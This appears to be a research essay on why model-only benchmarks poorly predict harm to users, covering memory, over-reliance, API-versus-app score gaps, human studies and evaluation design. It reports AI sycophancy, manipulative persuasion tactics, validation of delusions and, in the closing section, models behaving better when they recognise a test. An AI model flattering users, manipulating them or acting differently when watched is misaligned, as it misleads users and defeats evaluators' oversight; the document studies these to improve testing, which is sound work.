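This kind of error is hard for users to notice because the wrong answer matches what they already believe. Someone who thinks the two cold remedies are safe together won't be surprised when a chatbot agrees. They also never see the answer they would have received without memory, and if the model doesn't mention the stored belief, they can't tell that it affected the answer. It might help if the chatbot mentioned what it had stored. Saying "You've told me you usually take both" at least shows the user where the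 advice came from and lets them question it.

Average ratings hide the problem further. Suppose users give 5.8 out of 7 to an answer that agrees with them and 5.5 to one that corrects them. Suppose also that memory raises the number of answers that wrongly agree from 5 in 100 to 15, and that the rest correct the user. The average rating would then rise by 0.03, even though wrong answers had tripled. Akbulut and colleagues could not have detected a change that small, since the standard error for memory's effect on perceived competence was 0.14. A company that judged its memory feature by user ratings would see no reason to change it. Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to ChatGPT that had looked good in early tests with users.

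To test whether memory leads people into error, researchers would have to record participants' beliefs, wait about a week, and then have participants ask a chatbot about the same matters. They could randomly vary whether the model has access to the recorded beliefs and, when it does, whether it mentions them. Participants would then have to make a choice with something at stake, so that researchers could count how often they follow right and wrong answers. If people follow more wrong answers when the model has access to their beliefs, whether or not it mentions them, a benchmark without users would give adequate warning. If this happens mainly when the model says that it remembers, such a benchmark would miss most of the harm.

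## Whether model test results predict harm to users

Bad advice does harm only when someone acts on it, so its harm depends on two chances:

harm rate = chance that an answer is wrong × chance that the user follows a wrong answer

A model-only test estimates how often answers are wrong. Measuring over-reliance, which is how often people follow those wrong answers, requires human participants. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers about medicines wrong and people follow 40% of those. Then 2% of its answers lead someone to do something unsafe. If a new voice raises over-reliance to 60%, that rate rises to 3%, even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

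The formula gives every mistake equal weight and excludes harm to people who reject good advice. It still shows when a model's test score would mislead someone choosing a product.

### When an interface changes the ranking

Suppose Model A gives wrong answers 5% of the time and Model B does so 8% of the time. In a text app, people follow 40% of the wrong answers from either model. The table gives invented harm rates for the text app and for two possible voices.

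| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5% | 8% |
| Harm in text (people follow 40% of wrong answers) | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Harm with a voice that affects both alike (60%) | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Harm with a voice that affects them differently (90% for A, 45% for B) | 4.5% | 3.6% |

If the voice affects both models alike, Model B is 1.6 times as harmful as Model A with or without it. A buyer who relies on the model test still picks the safer product, but underestimates how much harm it will do. If the voice affects the models differently, the same buyer may pick the more harmful product. This could happen if Model A's rare mistakes are fluent and confident, and a voice makes them very convincing, while Model B tends to hedge and listeners notice.

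A researcher who had measured all four combinations of model and interface could test for this with a regression:

log(harm) = a + b·ModelB + c·Voice + d·(ModelB × Voice)

ModelB is 1 for Model B and 0 for Model A, and Voice is 1 for voice and 0 for text. The coefficient b compares the two models in text, c is the voice's effect on Model A, and d, the interaction effect, is the voice's effect on Model B minus its effect on Model A. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, d is zero when the voice multiplies both harm rates by the same factor, such as 1.5. In the table's last row, the voice multiplies Model A's harm rate by 2.25 and Model B's by only 1.125, so d is the logarithm of 0.5. Model B is 1.6 times as harmful as Model A in text but 0.8 times as harmful with the voice.

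An interaction effect doesn't always reverse a ranking. If d were the logarithm of 0.8, Model B would still be 1.28 times as harmful as Model A with the voice. Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. Without logarithms, even the voice that multiplies harm by the same factor for both models would produce an interaction, because harm rises by 1 percentage point for Model A and 1.6 for Model B. Evaluators should therefore check whether the order of the models changes, not only whether the interaction is statistically significant.

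### The same questions in the app and through the API

A model's error rate may be different in the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the public websites. They used nine benchmarks and asked each question five times by each route. They turned off memory and other personal settings, opened a new chat for each question, and disabled web search or, for Gemini, told the model not to use it.

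All seven systems did worse on the website than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Their order also often changed. The rank correlation between the API and website rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. On a test of common-sense reasoning, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% on the website.

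That average understates how stable the rankings are when systems differ a lot. The correlation was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on a general exam where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. With scores that close, some systems would probably change places even between two rounds of API tests. The study's main regression allows the gap between API and website to vary by benchmark but not by system. Wang and colleagues estimate each system's gap separately, at between 1.9 and 4.6 points, which is too little to reorder systems that are far apart.

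Sycophancy is an exception. One benchmark uses Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Each post is paired with a version that reverses who was at fault, and a model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API, and one version of Gemini scored 19 points worse. A developer who ran this test only through the API would have underestimated how sycophantic these models are on the website.

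Adding a system prompt barely changed the gap between API and website results. For five of the systems, Wang and colleagues put publicly circulated copies of the companies' prompts before the API questions, and the average gap, ignoring its direction, fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The companies also don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers on the website, so part of the gap may come from comparing two slightly different models. Whatever the cause, the API doesn't reliably reproduce what users get.

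### What people leave out

Tests that collect answers from the real website still leave out the person asking. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that language models in the study identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when working alone, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

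A tester gives the model a complete description of the case, but patients don't know which facts a doctor would need. The paper calls this the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

People with medical training may do better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students worked on cases with or without a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The cases differed from those in the Oxford study, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to training. The trial does show that people working with a model don't always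 do poorly.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, examined more closely how results change when people take part. They took 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement from a standard benchmark and asked GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, each question 50 times. For their main study, they then randomly assigned each of 650 people one of the two models as a chatbot. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned ten cents for each right answer.

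When the researchers tested the models alone and allowed only a single letter as the answer, the models' scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When they let the models answer freely and then extracted the choice, the difference fell to 10 points. This more natural test roughly halved the error without involving any users.

The remaining error greatly exaggerated the better model's advantage. When the models gave free-text answers on their own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Its lead shrank to 9 points among people who could go straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points among people who had to attempt the question themselves first. The benchmark ranked the models correctly, but a company using it to decide whether the better model was worth a higher price could have made the wrong choice.

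GPT-4o lost much of its advantage because people's questions were worse than the benchmark's. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person got the answer wrong, although GPT-4o alone had answered the same question correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these people had asked a related question instead of copying the original, often leaving out a fact the model needed. This affected Llama less, partly because it made more mistakes for people to catch.

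These failures are different from over-reliance. Most of the people had no right answer to accept or reject, so making them more trusting or more sceptical would have helped little. Similarly, the person with the cold might ask whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning the cold remedy. The model could answer that question sensibly, and the person could follow the answer and take a double dose of acetaminophen.

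Both studies show what happens when a person uses a model, but neither tested a surface cue. The models they used are now old, and a newer model that asks for missing facts might lose less accuracy. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes such behavior in terms a tester can score from text, including whether an assistant asks the key questions before it gives advice and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

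Simulated users are another possible substitute for people. Chang and colleagues trained a model on their participants' conversations and had it question the chatbots. For GPT-4o, using this simulator instead of testing the model alone raised the correlation with real people's accuracy on each question from 0.49 to 0.63. For Llama, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. A simulator like this might help testers find questions that people tend to ask badly, but it can't show whether hearing the answer spoken would make someone believe it.

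### Links, doubts and warnings

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and links affect over-reliance. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable links to sources.

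Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links also raised acceptance of right answers, though by less, and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Yet both features made people more confident in their final answers and led them to rate the response as better justified. A company that collected only ratings would have seen an improvement in both cases and could not have told that explanations increased over-reliance while links reduced it.

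People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This finding is more tentative because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not put them there on purpose, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

Links can also mislead people. In an experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that adding references to AI-written search results raised trust by the same amount whether the links worked or were broken or invented. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

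These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. A link can make an answer look better to everyone and still protect the people who open it, if it leads to something relevant. The effect of links on harm therefore probably depends on the model. Links could help users find mistakes when a model cites real evidence, but make answers seem more trustworthy than they are when it invents references. Such an interaction between model and interface could reverse a ranking of models, though none of these three experiments compared models to look for it.

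Li and Aral also coloured parts of the text to show how certain the AI was. This lowered trust and made people less willing to share the results. They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but their design doesn't quite support that. Some people saw only orange marks, for low confidence, while others also saw green marks, for high confidence. Nobody saw green marks alone, so the orange ones might explain the whole effect. The experiment also didn't measure how many wrong answers people accepted.

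The researchers also tested a feature that showed what share of users had supposedly found an answer helpful. They picked the figures at random, but high ones still raised trust and low ones reduced it. People who trusted AI results more also spent less time evaluating them. That fits the fear that trust leads to carelessness, but it is only a correlation, and being in a hurry may make people both trust results more and spend less time evaluating them.

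The text a model writes can affect over-reliance as much as how the app displays it. In their trial of personalised advice, Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. If this holds more widely, a model that argues well could make fewer mistakes than other models and still do more harm, because people would follow a larger share of its mistaken advice.

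Evidence about warnings is thinner, and some of it comes from records of ordinary use. Biswas and Lin compared what users did after different kinds of answers, adjusting for topic, model and length. When an answer suggested checking the evidence, the ratio of users who checked to users who carried on was 23% higher, and the ratio for users who objected was 24% higher. Users also checked and objected more after disclaimers. The models may have added warnings mainly to answers that deserved suspicion, so the warnings may not have caused the extra scrutiny. The study covers only warnings that the model wrote, and users might soon stop noticing a permanent notice under the chat box.

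### What conversation logs can and cannot show

Biswas and Lin had 489,283 pairs of answers and replies from real conversations, far more than any of these experiments could collect. Logs like these show what users see and how they react to it. About 32% of the answers that users could have checked appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may be missing from the records, but many users evidently read about evidence they couldn't open.

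In the logs, users also questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. They checked or challenged 28.7% of answers overall, but at least 70% in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations. A test that assumed one typical user would miss this variation, as well as the differences in vulnerability that Kempermann and colleagues found to affect safety ratings.

None of this gives the over-reliance rate, because the logs don't show which answers were wrong. If 5% were wrong, users who questioned 28.7% of all answers might have questioned every wrong one or none of them. The logs also don't show whether someone took the medicine. Fact-checking a sample of the answers would estimate the error rate and show whether users question wrong answers more often than correct ones. Researchers would still have to ask users what they did next or follow them up.

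The logs also provide weak evidence about the effects of interfaces. They come from two collections with different models, users and ways of saving conversations. In one collection, answers that displayed the model's reasoning were associated more with challenging than with checking, while the other showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator with only one collection could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of displaying reasoning.

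### When the words alone do harm

The best evidence for testing models by themselves comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first tested 11 models without users. On Reddit posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models said an average of 51% of the time that the writer was not at fault.

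They then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined being the person who had asked for advice, and saw an AI response that either supported that person or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

People who got sycophantic answers were more convinced they were in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Even so, they rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

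These effects occurred without a voice, face or delay. In the first experiment, the effects of sycophancy held whether the AI wrote like a human or a machine. The chatbot in the second experiment supported users about as often as commercial models do, so its behaviour was not artificially extreme. A developer could learn something about harm by counting how often a model takes the user's side. Users' ratings would hide this harm, because people preferred the answers that made them less willing to make amends.

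Cheng and colleagues' two experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that didn't, but neither included a group that received no advice. The second chatbot's criticism may therefore have made people more willing to apologise, which would explain part of the difference between the groups. In the live experiment, no one else judged who was right in each participant's conflict. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, and some who didn't intend to apologise may have done so anyway.

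Testers can use a sycophancy score without recruiting people, but they should collect the answers from each version of the product. Cheng's experiments support the link between sycophantic text and its effects on people, but Wang and colleagues found large differences between the API's and the website's answers on a similar Reddit test. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, ChatGPT's engaging voice ignored users' boundaries more than four times as often as the text version did.

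Some behaviours predict harm to users less well than sycophancy does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. Some versions of the model had instructions to change the person's mind using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate.

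In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one such tactic when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Both versions persuaded people more than the cards did on most measures, but neither reliably outperformed the other. A model-only test that counted tactics would have rated the version with those instructions more than three times as manipulative, even though the two versions had much the same effect on people.

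Both versions could also use honest arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion, since the researchers counted anyone who changed their mind, whatever the reason. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and casting other people as enemies was correlated with more, but these correlations don't establish cause, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. The model also used more of the tactics with simulated users than with real people, so a test without real people could also have produced too high a count.

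The results also varied by place and subject. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US. The model was most persuasive about investments and least persuasive about supplements. A single score for manipulation can't predict all of these effects. But trying to manipulate people is wrong even when it fails, so a developer still has reason to count the attempts.

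### Several models with several interfaces

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on programming, comes closest to the design needed for the regression. In it, 243 people wrote code with no AI, with suggestions that appeared as they typed, or with a chat window. Three families of models, from weak to fairly strong, supplied both the suggestions and the chat. GPT-4o was available only in chat.

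As in ChatBench, models with better benchmark scores tended to help people more, with both interfaces, but the size of the benefit was much harder to predict from the scores. In chat, the middle model scored 19% higher than the weakest on a coding benchmark, and people finished tasks about 23% faster with it. The next model up scored 85% higher than the middle one, but people were only about 8% faster with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

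The interface affected people's opinions more than their performance. They rated chat as clearly more helpful than automatic suggestions, although they performed about equally well with both. They rated the middle model as the least helpful, even though they worked faster with it than with the weakest model. Its chat replies took around ten seconds, twice as long as the others'. Several people complained about the delay, but Mozannar and colleagues found no significant effect on performance.

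This study could not isolate the effect of surface cues, because its two interfaces sent the models different inputs and used differently trained versions of them. Each combination of model and interface had only about 25 to 35 people, too few to detect a modest interaction effect. The study also measured speed and completed tasks, not how often people accepted faulty code. ChatBench combined two models with two ways of using them, while Wang's study and Gringras's scaffold experiment compared many combinations without any users. None of these studies combined several models with several voices, delays or faces and counted the wrong answers that people followed.

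Until someone runs that experiment, a model's score is most useful when the harm comes mainly from the model's words and studies with people have already confirmed it, as with sycophancy. Scores can also reveal a large difference in accuracy between two models, which is likely to remain when the interface changes. They can't show how much harm a product does, or which of two closely matched models is safer in a particular app. They provide little evidence about harm that begins with a fact the user forgot to mention, and none about whether a voice makes the person with the cold more likely to take the second medicine.

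## How to test a product, and what it costs

The cheapest way to test a product is to run existing model evaluation questions through the app. This shows what the model outputs inside the product. Finding out what users believe and do costs far more because it requires human participants, sometimes thousands.

### Sending existing tests through the app

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API over 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The language model Kimi K2 played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-science. Research assistants copied each message by hand between Kimi K2 and the website. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and for helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

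GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller gap, with more harmful behaviour on the website. Testing through the API still ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the difference between them. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 on the website and, by the same figures, roughly six times as much through the API. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at just 0.41, though the main results held when GPT-5 did the grading.

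Other comparisons confirm that the gap between API and app scores has no fixed direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed pseudo-science. GPT-4.1 scored 22 points lower on the web than through the API, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models gave less hostile answers to personality questionnaires through the API than through their chat interfaces. A tester therefore can't predict an app's score by adjusting the API score by a standard amount.

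The gap also changes over time. In November 2025, a version of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, scored about 75 for endorsing pseudo-science through the API and 72 on the web. Within three months, the score for Grok's default interface on X had fallen almost to zero, while the API score stayed at 75. APIs can change too, and Kirgis and colleagues saw one reverse its behaviour in two months. If a tester tries the API in March and the app in May, an update between the two tests can look like an effect of the app. Wang and colleagues avoided this by preparing each question in every system, then submitting all the copies within seconds of each other.

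Testing a product through its app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' defences against bots. They asked each of 1,458 questions five times, which takes about six days per system at that rate. They had already cut six of their nine benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858. Asking all 28,659 five times would have taken about four months. At the same rate, Joy and Farhan's sycophancy test, which has 600 cases of five messages each, would take two and a half days.

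The app can also display text that an API test never collects. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's answers to health questions in ChatGPT and through the API. In ChatGPT, every answer followed a short preamble about how the model intended to approach the question, but the API responses had no preamble. Users may judge an answer partly by such a preamble, as they did with the "thinking" panel that Cox and colleagues tested, so a tester should save everything the user sees.

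### The Singapore guide

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives practical advice on setting up such tests. It recommends that evaluators reproduce the tools, safeguards and filters that surround the model, along with any memory or earlier conversation that could affect its answers. Tools should return realistic results, and the test should run in isolation so that it doesn't, for example, issue a real refund.

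The institute also says that evaluators should access the system as its users do, "such as via API". That works for a company whose own software calls the API, but it is poor advice for a consumer app, because the API and the website differ.

The guide deals almost entirely with input components and the system's outputs and actions. It mentions response time only alongside computing cost, as a practical matter, not as something that might change what people believe. It doesn't discuss voices, faces or typing indicators, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a new voice makes people accept more wrong answers.

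Its advice on pass marks would be useful for any product test. Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and developers must fix them and test again. Telling someone to take two medicines containing acetaminophen would surely be one of these. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or a human. But even if a tester sees no failures in 100 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

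### Simulated users

A simulated user can keep a conversation going for 20 turns and respond to the model's output, and testers can repeat the exercise hundreds of times at little cost. This reveals faults that a fixed script misses, such as a model that gives sensible warnings at first but gradually starts to go along with a delusion. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend simulations for situations that would be unethical to stage with real people.

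The results depend on the character the simulator plays. Kirgis and colleagues instructed theirs to play a "seeker", so their figures measure how ChatGPT responds to someone searching for hidden meaning, not to a typical user. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that simulators can also reduce people to stereotypes, especially people from marginalised groups.

Simulated users are least useful for testing the effects of surface cues. A nine-second pause doesn't make a language model impatient or impressed, and an animated face has no effect on a program that receives only text. A tester could add "the reply took nine seconds" to the simulator's input, but its response would only be a guess at how a person would react. Giving the simulator a synthetic voice would only help to test whether the app recognizes speech correctly.

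Researchers could make a simulator's guesses about users more useful by checking them against experiments with people. Suppose experiments had already measured how ten interface cues affect people's acceptance of wrong answers. Researchers could adjust the simulator using seven of those results and see whether it predicted the other three. If it did, they could use it to choose which new cues to test first. They would need to check it again for a very different cue, since accurate predictions about response delays would be little evidence that it could predict the effect of a face.

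### How many people an experiment needs

To measure a surface cue's effect on people, researchers can randomly give the cue to half the participants and compare the two groups. The number they need depends on the effect size *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people in each group is then approximately

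n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

This gives about 390 people per group for d = 0.2 and about 175 for d = 0.3. If 40% of people normally follow a wrong answer, d = 0.2 corresponds to a rise to 50%, and d = 0.3 to a rise to 55%. Tan's experiment on delays had 80 people per group, enough to reliably detect effects of about d = 0.44 but not the smaller effects Tan reported.

| What researchers want to detect | Total number of people |
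|---|---|
| An effect of d = 0.3 | 350 |
| An effect of d = 0.2 | 780 |
| A cue whose effect is 0.2 larger with one model than with another | 3,120 |
| A rise in harmful outcomes from 2% to 3% | 7,600 |

Detecting a difference between two effects takes four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. To measure one effect, researchers compare two halves of their sample. To find out whether a voice does more harm with Model A than with Model B, they have to compare four quarters (each model with and without the voice). Each quarter's average is less certain than a half's, and the comparison combines the errors of all four. If the difference is only 0.1, the number of people rises fourfold again, to about 12,500. Interaction effects are the best reason to test the model and interface together, but they require the largest samples.

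Researchers can recruit fewer people by collecting more data from each person. If everyone judges four wrong answers instead of one, and each person's judgements correlate at 0.2, the study needs about 155 people per group instead of 390. If everyone tries both versions of the app, and their scores on the two correlate at 0.5, about 200 people in total are enough. But people who try both versions may notice what has changed and guess the purpose of the study.

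### Five cues and three models

Suppose a company wants to test a nine-second delay, typing dots, a voice, an animated face and a notice that the app has saved a memory, each with three models. Fifteen separate experiments, each able to detect an effect of d = 0.2, would need 11,700 people.

A factorial design needs only a fifth as many people, because each person provides evidence about all five cues. The company randomly assigns each person one of the three models and then independently switches each cue on or off, which creates 3 × 2⁵ = 96 versions of the app. With 2,340 people, each version has only about 24 users, but each model has 780. About 390 of those hear the voice and 390 don't. The same 780 also split about evenly between those who see the dots and those who don't, and likewise for the other cues.

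To detect a difference of 0.2 between a cue's effects on any two of the models, the company would need 1,560 people per model, or 4,680 in total. Five separate experiments would need 23,400 people. If each session costs $8 in pay and fees, an invented but plausible figure, the factorial design would cost about $37,000 and the separate experiments about $187,000.

The company could cut the number of people to 780 by measuring only each cue's average effect across the three models, but it might miss a serious problem. If a voice has an effect of 0.3 with one model and none with the other two, the average is 0.1, and a test with 780 people would detect an effect that small less than a third of the time.

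A factorial design also has to include some odd products, such as a silent face that shows typing dots, and each cue's measured effect is an average over all the products tested. If the face matters only when it speaks, that average will understate its effect in a real talking avatar. With five cues and three models there are 15 comparisons, so even if no cue has any effect, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will look significant by chance. The company should therefore treat the results as a shortlist and retest the important ones with new people.

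### Real conversations and field trials

Real conversations can reveal events too rare for a laboratory study. If one user in 5,000 becomes convinced that the chatbot is a person, an experiment with 800 people will probably include no such user, but a company's records may include thousands. Outsiders mostly have to rely on public collections such as WildChat. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the users in these collections are self-selected and may not be typical.

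These records rarely show what caused what unless people are randomly assigned to different versions, as they were on the French government website. A company could do this by introducing a new voice through an A/B test.

A field trial follows randomly assigned people for weeks as they use the product in ordinary life. It can detect dependence, fading novelty and changes in what people do away from the screen. Trials need many more people when researchers count actual harm instead of ratings. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 7,600 people. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 takes more than 150,000, which in practice only a company with a popular product can manage.

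Long trials also lose participants. At the MIT and OpenAI trial's completion rate, researchers who need 780 people to finish would have to enrol about 2,000. They also need the company to keep the participants' version of the app unchanged for the whole trial, or they won't know which product they tested. And a trial that compares individuals can miss wider changes, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. If pharmacies cut staff because people stop asking pharmacists about medicines, both groups in the trial will feel the effects.

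### The ARIA programme

The US standards institute, NIST, has tried combining several methods in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators send an application prewritten prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for ordinary tasks. NIST hoped that large numbers of conversations from field testing would show whether, how often and for whom an application does good or harm.

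*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a person's diet, or give accurate travel advice. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

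Annotators assessed 508 conversations. In 49 (18%) of the 267 judgements that NIST (2025) calls calibrated, they found that an application had broken its rules by revealing something forbidden or withholding something allowed. This percentage isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users would see a failure, because some testers were trying to cause one.

NIST combined the annotators' judgements with testers' questionnaires to give scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It published three examples:

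| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, since they did different tasks. But each application's scores also vary between levels, and in all three examples the overall score equals the application's worst score at any level. The television guide looked safest in model testing and riskiest with ordinary users, while the meal planner showed the reverse, so model testing was not consistently too harsh or too lenient. The prompts may explain part of this. The meal planner had to handle a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and ordinary users may have asked for easier things.

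The field testers also said whether they trusted the application and could rely on it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. The answers about trust and reliance did not count towards the published scores, and the questionnaire did not measure over-reliance.

In ARIA's field tests, NIST reached each application through an API and people used it in NIST's test environment, so the companies' own interfaces were not tested. If a company's app normally spoke or showed typing dots, the pilot did not measure the effect of those features. A future round could easily measure the effect of the company's real interface by randomly giving it to half the field testers.

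NIST now presents ARIA mainly as a source of guidance. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes it as "providing resources for organizations to evaluate their systems", and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations. The programme's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists documents from the pilot and a 2024 workshop but no results from a second round. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA doesn't certify products, so a company can't use it to show that its app has passed.

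### Making results comparable

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* proposes a fixed-scaffolding protocol to make companies' results comparable. The protocol wraps every model in the same four system prompts, which come from the paper's experiment on Claude, GPT-4o and Llama. In the same paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe a larger version of that experiment, with people.

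Each participant would use all four wrappers, in varying order so that none always comes first. The tasks would contain requirements that people don't state, such as a dietary restriction when planning a trip. Researchers would measure whether the result met those requirements, whether people's confidence matched the system's accuracy, and whether people could explain afterwards what the system had done. They would also compare how many mistakes the user and the system each corrected.

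People may carry habits from one wrapper to the next. If the app has just asked someone about allergies, they might mention them unprompted in the next task and make the plain wrapper look better than it is. Varying the order spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it. Vishwarupe and colleagues call for a power analysis but don't give a number of participants. The protocol also has no standard interface, but researchers could add one by running every wrapper with the same text box and the same voice.

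Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting results as an alignment profile instead of a single score. The profile has six entries: the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about its interactions with users, the scaffolding, the setting and users, and the configurations to which the claim applies. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. A company with a health app might report that the model resisted pressure about acetaminophen in 94% of scripted conversations, with the real system prompt and no memories. It would also have to state that nobody had tested voice mode or measured what patients did. This would stop the company from presenting the 94% as a fact about its patients, though it wouldn't make the app safer. The profile should also include the date and the version of the app, since Grok's results became misleading within three months.

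### Protecting participants

An experiment on over-reliance has to give people wrong answers, and an experiment on dependence may make some people dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues advise AI researchers to adopt the practices of fields with more experience of these risks, including preparing participants, asking for their feedback and debriefing them. A debriefing can correct a wrong answer, but it may do less for someone who has spent a month growing attached to a chatbot.

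Researchers can often study a dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. To study advice about painkillers, they could show people pictures of fictional medicine boxes, pay them for choosing a safe combination, and tell them the right answer immediately afterwards. People may be more careful with real medicine, so researchers could use the results to compare the risks of different voices more reliably than to estimate how many patients would be harmed. When a product already has a suspect feature, researchers can randomly remove it for some volunteers, which exposes nobody to anything new.

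The people evaluators most need to study are the hardest to protect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulations for research on young people and emotional attachment, but a simulator can't become attached, and nobody can fully check its predictions about teenagers without evidence from teenagers. One compromise is to start with low-risk adults, watch for early signs of harm and decide in advance what would stop the trial. Sample size is also an ethical matter, because a trial of 40 people that could detect only an enormous effect exposes them to risk and teaches evaluators almost nothing.

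### When the model recognises the test

Models increasingly recognise tests, as Lawrence Chan told Axios, and if a model behaves better when it recognises one, its score will be misleading. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of a tester's conversations as tests, the tester will measure a rate of 1.8%, but the rate for users will be 5% because their conversations don't look like tests.

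Testing through the app only partly solves the problem of tests looking different from real use. The system prompt will be real, but an account with no history that sends 600 neatly written medical questions still looks unusual. Adding invented memories and spelling mistakes might help, as might using messages from real users who have agreed to share them. Experiments with people produce more natural conversations, though participants who all discuss the same assigned topic may also look suspicious.

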